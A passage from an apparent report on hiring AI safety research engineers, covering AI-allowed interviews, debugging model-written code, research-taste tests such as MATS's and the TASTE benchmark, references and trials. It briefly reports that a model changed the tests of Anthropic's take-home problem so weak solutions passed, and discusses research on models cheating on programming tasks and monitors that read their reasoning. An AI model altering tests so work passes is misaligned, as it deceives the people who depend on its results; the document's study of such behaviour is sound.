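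Google also planned to let candidates use its Gemini assistant in interviews for some early and mid-career roles in the US, in a pilot starting in the second half of 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*. Candidates find bugs in existing code and improve it, and interviewers assess how they debug, write prompts and check the output. Microsoft limited such interviews to teams that focus on AI and made using the assistant optional, according to IGotAnOffer, an interview coaching company. LeadDev's *Think the technical interview is dead?* (2026) finds that smaller companies have been quicker to adopt these interviews.

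Interviews that allow AI are closer to a research engineer's job than tests without it. But they reward familiarity with a particular tool, and a candidate who types fast and has a good model can look very capable for an hour. Candidates should all get the same model and a practice session beforehand. Jane Street sensibly tells candidates that they don't need a polished method for working with agents.

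### Longer projects

With more time, candidates can show skills that don't fit into an hour, such as building tools, abandoning a bad approach and noticing that a result looks wrong. The best entries to Hume's original test came from people who ignored the time limit, some of whom wrote small compilers. Longer tasks also used to be harder for models, which is why he thought it safe to allow AI in 2023.

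This advantage is disappearing for unsupervised projects. OpenAI's agents already complete some four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and a take-home project is usually better specified than real work. A longer deadline also gives candidates more time to let an agent run. Someone with a full-time job or children may have only a weekend for the task, while another candidate has two weeks.

A paid trial with the team avoids some of these problems, because colleagues can watch how someone handles a vague request or a failed experiment. In April 2025, Orosz suggested in *Tech hiring* that trial days and longer trial periods might return. A fellowship can itself serve as the trial, with an extension for those who do well. For a permanent job, a week's trial is a lot to ask of someone who is already employed, so it makes most sense for the last two or three candidates.

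### Debugging model-written code

Checking code is a growing part of the work, and errors in agents' code can be easy to miss. According to Mintlify, when Anthropic released its take-home problem, every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. The people who submitted these entries either hadn't compared the test files with the originals, which takes a few seconds, or had seen the changes and submitted anyway.

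An employer can turn this kind of failure into a test by giving candidates code from an agent and asking whether they would trust the result. The test suits research engineers because a wrong experiment often runs without any error message. Its answer is also harder to memorise than the answer to a standard algorithm question.

It is hard to design a debugging test with faults that a model doesn't catch at once. One of King's candidates found that a model, used outside the interview, revealed every bug when asked only to describe the code. Ordinary bugs, such as a loop that runs once too often, are therefore suitable only for tests without AI. If AI is allowed, faults that depend on the experiment's purpose are better. For example, a program that counts crashed runs as cheating may follow its instructions exactly, and the candidate has to realise that the instructions are wrong.

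### Defending submitted work

Candidates can also submit code written with any tools they like and then answer questions about it. IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026) describes interviews in which candidates could use their usual AI assistant. About 20% could not explain how their solutions worked, and one who had produced a correct solution couldn't say what its first line did.

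The article doesn't give the number of candidates, so the 20% is only a rough guide. But it shows why a working program is no longer enough to show a candidate's skill. The interviewer needed only one simple question to find this out. Questions about changing the code are harder to prepare for than questions about the code as it stands. An interviewer could ask what would break if the input were ten times larger, or have the candidate change one function on the spot.

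An articulate candidate can study a model's code overnight and defend it well. By then the candidate understands the code, which is what the employer wants, but a good defense doesn't show whether they would have found the solution themselves. Nervous people and those speaking a second language may explain good work badly, so they should be allowed to point at the code, draw, or run an example.

| Format | What it can still show | Main weakness |
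|---|---|---|
| Supervised test without AI | Whether someone can read and write code unaided | Less like the job |
| Interview with AI | How someone directs a model and checks its output | Depends on the model and on practice with the tool |
| Unsupervised project | What someone can deliver with AI | A model may have done nearly all of it |
| Paid trial | How someone handles vague tasks and failures | Expensive, and hard for people with jobs |
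| Debugging model-written code | Whether someone notices a wrong result | Models find ordinary bugs immediately |
| Defence of submitted work | Whether someone understands the code | Can't show who had the ideas |

### A sample test for a research engineer

Most of these formats are short enough to combine. Suppose an AI safety group is hiring a research engineer. It gives each candidate a version of the probe experiment that Ravi's agent wrote in the earlier example, with its reported accuracy of 94% and three planted faults. The data contain the duplicate prompts that Mei found, the code leaves failed runs out of the average, and all the test prompts are longer than the ordinary ones, so the probe might only be measuring length.

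1. **20 minutes without AI.** The candidate reads the main file, explains what it does and predicts what will happen if the interviewer changes two lines.
2. **60 minutes with a model that the group provides.** The candidate decides whether the 94% is correct, fixes what they can and writes three sentences on what the result means.
3. **20 minutes of questions without AI.** The interviewer asks about one of the changes, about a suggestion from the model that the candidate rejected, and about what the candidate would check next.

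The interviewer gives points for each fault found and more for showing how much it matters, for example by removing the duplicates and running the probe again. Candidates should lose points for confidently reporting faults that don't exist, because otherwise the best strategy would be to submit every complaint the model generates.

Before each round of hiring, someone should give the 60-minute task to the best available model with a one-line prompt. If the model finds all three faults, the group should replace them or put more weight on the parts done without AI. The interviews take about 33 hours for 20 candidates, and trying the task on a model adds about one more. Hume's experience suggests repeating this trial whenever a new model comes out.

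## Assess a candidate's research judgement

A candidate who finds all three planted faults in the probe experiment has shown that she can check a result, but not that she would choose experiments worth running. The ability to choose well, called research taste, matters more when agents do the work, because a group can then try almost any idea and has to decide which ones deserve its attention. Researchers have tested taste much less than coding, and many employers still rely on the opinion of someone who has worked with the candidate.

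### What research taste covers

*Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In a review of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues also include deciding which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, and when to abandon a line of research. This wider definition suits hiring better because a new fellow often gets a question from a mentor and then makes dozens of smaller choices alone, such as which two of six experiments to rerun.

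In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills AI safety needs. It described taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Senior engineers were getting much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they noticed badly designed code and had the model fix it. Interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people who mainly run experiments. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

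In *LeetCode Isn't the Job*, an employer describes a search in which the final four candidates were all technically strong. The employer chose between them on judgement, including whether they considered data leakage without the interviewer prompting them.

Some teams lack people to implement ideas more than they lack ideas. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Wiblin that this is true of his team. The obviously useful safety features have to go into Gemini, where one change can disrupt many other things. A committee should therefore work out how many research decisions the candidate will make before it gives taste much weight.

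### MATS's research-taste test

For summer 2026, many MATS mentors in experimental research asked applicants to take a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares 393 people's scores with mentors' decisions. The test scores predicted whether a mentor would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.634. The main application score did about as well for the same people (0.624), but the two scores were barely correlated (0.03), so the test seems to measure something that the application misses.

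| Result | Applicants | Average score | Number whom mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 6 (12%) |
| Flagged for misuse of AI | 24 | 64.2 | 3 (12%) |

MATS found that combining the two scores raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669. That is about four times the gain from the coding test, though it could still be due to chance. The scores of ranked applicants and the others overlapped a lot. In MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the middle half of the ranked applicants scored between 50 and 60, and the middle half of the others between 45 and 55.

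As with the coding test, mentors presumably saw the scores, which would raise the AUC. MATS had no ratings of this cohort yet, so it is unknown whether high scorers make better fellows.

The 24 people flagged for misusing AI scored as high as the top tier. Mentors ranked three of them, but would have ranked about 11 if they had treated the group like the top tier. Graders may have been quicker to suspect impressive answers, which would raise this group's average. But the scores suggest that an applicant can reach the top tier with a model's help. Mentors probably passed over these people because of the flag, and an applicant who hid the help better would have looked excellent.

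The flagged answers also make the test look slightly worse than it is. A rough calculation from the tiers suggests that the AUC would be about 0.03 higher without them.

A high score on an unsupervised test like this may therefore reflect the model's judgement more than the applicant's. One remedy is to supervise the test and use a scenario that applicants haven't seen. MATS suggests cutting the test from two parts to one, since the parts overlap. A programme could use the time saved to talk briefly with applicants about their answers.

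### How far safety researchers agree

To grade a test of taste, someone has to decide which research ideas are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how far AI safety researchers agree about this and how well models predict their preferences. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They took 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. After adding some questions and removing others, they had 45.
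2. The model wrote new proposals in answer to each question, and they kept three per question, or 135 in all.
3. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four people scored each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
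4. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of people outside that researcher's discussion pair. Before the discussions, the preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed only 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. For the 92 pairs in the benchmark, agreement was 77%.

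Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers were guessing. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 53% then means that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% means that each is right 80% of the time. A majority vote among three researchers who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 68% of the time, so it helps to have several people score a candidate's ideas separately. But the calculation is too optimistic if the researchers share a mistaken assumption, because they will then agree on wrong answers.

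Baig and colleagues had a model classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A committee can reduce these disagreements by reading more slowly and including someone who knows the literature. The two most common causes are harder to remove. In 23%, researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

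The discussions may have helped partly by showing who had good reasons for their confidence. Confidence alone is a poor guide to expertise. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), 48 experts and 174 junior raters judged research ideas, and the experts were hardly more confident (3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for the junior raters).

### Is taste a stable trait?

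If taste is a stable trait, someone who shows good judgement on one problem should also show it on others. The two parts of the MATS test correlate at 0.64. If we treat them as two halves of one test, the standard formula 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*) gives a reliability of 0.78 for the whole test, where 1 would mean no random error. That is respectable for a short test, but both parts belong to the same exercise, and applicants who used a model probably did well on both. A better check would give the same people a problem from another field a month later.

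Different judges should also agree about who has good taste, but there is weaker evidence that they do. *TIGER* (2026) notes that researchers prefer different ideas, and trains a separate model to predict each person's preferences. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures whether models can predict which problems and methods a research community will choose, not whether those choices are good. By that measure, someone who saw the value of a problem that everyone else ignored would score badly.

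Taste also improves with practice. According to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, almost everyone starts out with poorly thought-out research ideas. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS fellows rated their own taste 1.35 points higher on a ten-point scale after the winter 2023–24 programme. A poor answer from an undergraduate is therefore weaker evidence about their future taste than the same answer from someone with five years' experience.

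Taste seems more like a set of skills that people learn within a field than a fixed talent. So it makes sense to test candidates on problems close to the job, and to be cautious about people moving from another field.

### Will taste remain a human advantage?

The best model on the TASTE benchmark, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. Most models did no better than chance. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Baig and colleagues report that it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched the researchers' preferences on only about a quarter of the other 18.

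One reason is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which researchers were instructed not to focus on. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 also strongly preferred proposals it judged important, while the researchers cared more about novelty. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so a model could lose points just for choosing differently from that person.

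On the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the researchers in *TASTE* could talk to each other, unlike the models. One of the creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Another commenter worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues chose two of 40 model-written proposals, lightly edited them and secretly entered them in the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The experts in *IdeaTaste* also didn't know which ideas came from AI, and they considered the AI's more unusual proposals less feasible than comparable human papers.

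People therefore still seem to have better taste than models, but the test used only 92 pairs. Newer models have come out since, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. An employer filling a permanent post should also look for people who can recognise when a model's idea is better than their own.

### References

A former colleague may have seen a candidate's judgement over a year, rather than in an hour's interview. The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Safety organisations have few senior people to supervise newcomers, and a hiring mistake wastes their limited time.

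The data from MATS support this only partly. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of other applicants. But the second group includes 412 people with no recorded referee, most of whom had probably dropped out early. Mentors ranked 8.9% of applicants who had referees only from elsewhere. Among applicants for experimental research who reached the last stage, having a safety referee predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.568.

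Such references were even less useful for predicting how people did as fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in the one cohort with data, mentors gave fellows with a safety referee an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Knowing about the referee added nothing to the prediction once MATS took reviewers' scores into account. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning did worse than those without one (7.18 against 7.67), and this gap was larger than the one for safety referees, which suggests that much of the difference in ratings is noise.

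MATS looked at where referees worked, however, and not at what they wrote. A detailed reference could be much better evidence. Some of the interviewees wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering taste, speed, communication and independence. A committee can ask for the same thing in a 15-minute call:

- How does the candidate compare with other people you have supervised, and how many is that?
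- Which important decision did they make without you or a model?
- Which of their ideas turned out badly, and how long did they take to drop it?

The second question is useful because a referee may otherwise praise a project whose main decisions came from the supervisor or an agent.

### Fellowships and trials

A fellowship gives a mentor months to watch someone choose experiments, react to bad results and ask for help. Even this may be too short, since some of MATS's interviewees said a three-month project often doesn't distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

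The right length of a trial depends on what the employer wants to know. Four weeks is probably enough to see how someone works with a team and handles a vague request. It is less likely to show whether they choose good problems, since a bad choice can take months to become obvious. An employer could include a small decision in the trial, for example by asking the candidate after two weeks whether to continue the project, change it or stop.

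Trials can mislead as well. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Beth Barnes, who was then running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, says she felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after long trials. Employers usually want to know how fast someone will improve, which is harder to see than current skill. Candidates' performance also seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. Candidates in the same round should therefore get similar supervision.

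First impressions are worse. In the same article, a senior safety researcher compared how promising 60 junior people had seemed at a first meeting with how promising they seemed now. The average change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 1.37 on a ten-point scale where most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

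### The advantage of knowing the right people

Employers who rely on direct experience and trusted referees will tend to hire from their own circles. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers and funders often live and work in the same few places, and a few ideas can come to dominate. Tests of taste can make this worse if evaluators define good taste as agreement with their own preferences. They will then hire people who share their mistakes, and take an outsider's unusual but good idea as a sign of poor judgement.

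Employers reply that vetting strangers takes time they don't have. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier. This explains why employers favor people they know, but it doesn't make the habit fair, and employers who do this learn little about how good the strangers are.

A better reply is that fellowships let outsiders earn a reference. This works only if outsiders can get into them. Applicants who already had a safety referee did better at MATS, but 140 of the 189 people mentors ranked had no such referee, so the route is open to newcomers. MATS's suggestion to show reviewers more prominently who has a safety referee seems unwise, because it would favour insiders, and having such a referee added nothing to predictions of how fellows did. It would be better to hide referees' employers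 until reviewers have scored the application, and to reserve some trial places for people nobody on the team knows.

### The limits of mentors' ratings

Studies of selection at MATS mostly use mentors' ratings to measure success. Application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in these ratings, and the higher figures are overstated. In the two cohorts with the highest figures, which had 67 and 55 fellows, MATS seems to have used about nine measures, and nine random numbers per fellow would have explained around 15% of the variation by chance. MATS concludes that an application can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that choosing among the top fifth is largely guesswork.

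The ratings may also be part of the problem. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with MATS's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of scores. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which one good impression raises every score, but the reason may instead be that able people do well on most things. None of the four scores measures taste, so even predicting them perfectly wouldn't show who chooses good problems.

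Fellows also write a research plan, which is probably the closest thing to a sample of their taste. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that grades for these plans correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, and almost not at all with later publications. Either the grades and the mentors' ratings measure different abilities, or at least one of them is mostly noise. A programme could find out more by having someone who hasn't spoken to the mentor read a fellow's project log and rate the decisions in it.

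### A sample interview about the candidate's own project

In *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, Yong and Joseph advise candidates to prepare for questions about what would change their minds. They say interviewers often want to see whether someone can defend a position against a weak objection but change it in response to a good one.

The questions below are for the doctoral student who studied whether a model's written reasoning gives any warning before it cheats on programming tasks. The student answers them without AI, which takes about 45 minutes.

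| Question | A good answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would anyone do differently if your result had been the opposite? | If there were no warning, developers should stop relying on monitors that read the reasoning and check the code instead. | Cheating is an important problem, so any result is useful. |
| What else could you have worked on? | She names a real alternative, such as whether training against cheating hides the warnings, and says why she couldn't afford it. | She took the first idea that a model suggested and didn't consider another. |
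| What early result would have made you stop? | Finding the same warnings just as often before honest solutions. | Nothing, because every result would have been interesting. |
| Suppose the warnings disappear on harder tasks. What would you do this week? | Read 20 examples to see whether the effect is real, then run the one comparison that separates the two likeliest explanations. | She lists a dozen experiments in no particular order. |
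| Perhaps the warnings only show that a task is hard, and models cheat more on hard tasks. | She accepts that this is possible and suggests comparing honest and dishonest attempts at the same task. | She insists that the original result is strong enough. |
| The reasoning may not show how the model really thinks, so isn't your result worthless? | No. A warning is useful if it predicts cheating, whether or not the reasoning is a true account. | She agrees and withdraws her conclusion. |
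| An agent can run 20 experiments tonight. Which would you leave out? | Those that couldn't change the conclusion, because someone still has to check and interpret them. | None, since they cost almost nothing. |

The interviewer raises the two objections to see whether the candidate can tell a good one from a bad one, and should make both in the same tone. Candidates can rehearse the general questions with a model, but they are less likely to have prepared for the invented result. The interviewer should change that result between candidates who may know each other.

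Two people should conduct the interview, one of them from another area of research. They should first score each answer separately, then discuss the largest differences and revise their scores. TASTE used a similar procedure. An unexpected answer deserves a good score if the reasons are sound, even if neither interviewer would have made the same choice.

For candidates without a project of their own, Yong and Joseph describe interviews built around an open problem, such as how to test whether a model is deceiving its developers. Strong candidates explain how they understand the question and what they would need to know, then propose a concrete first step and admit what they are unsure about. Weak candidates recite the right concepts without applying them to the problem.
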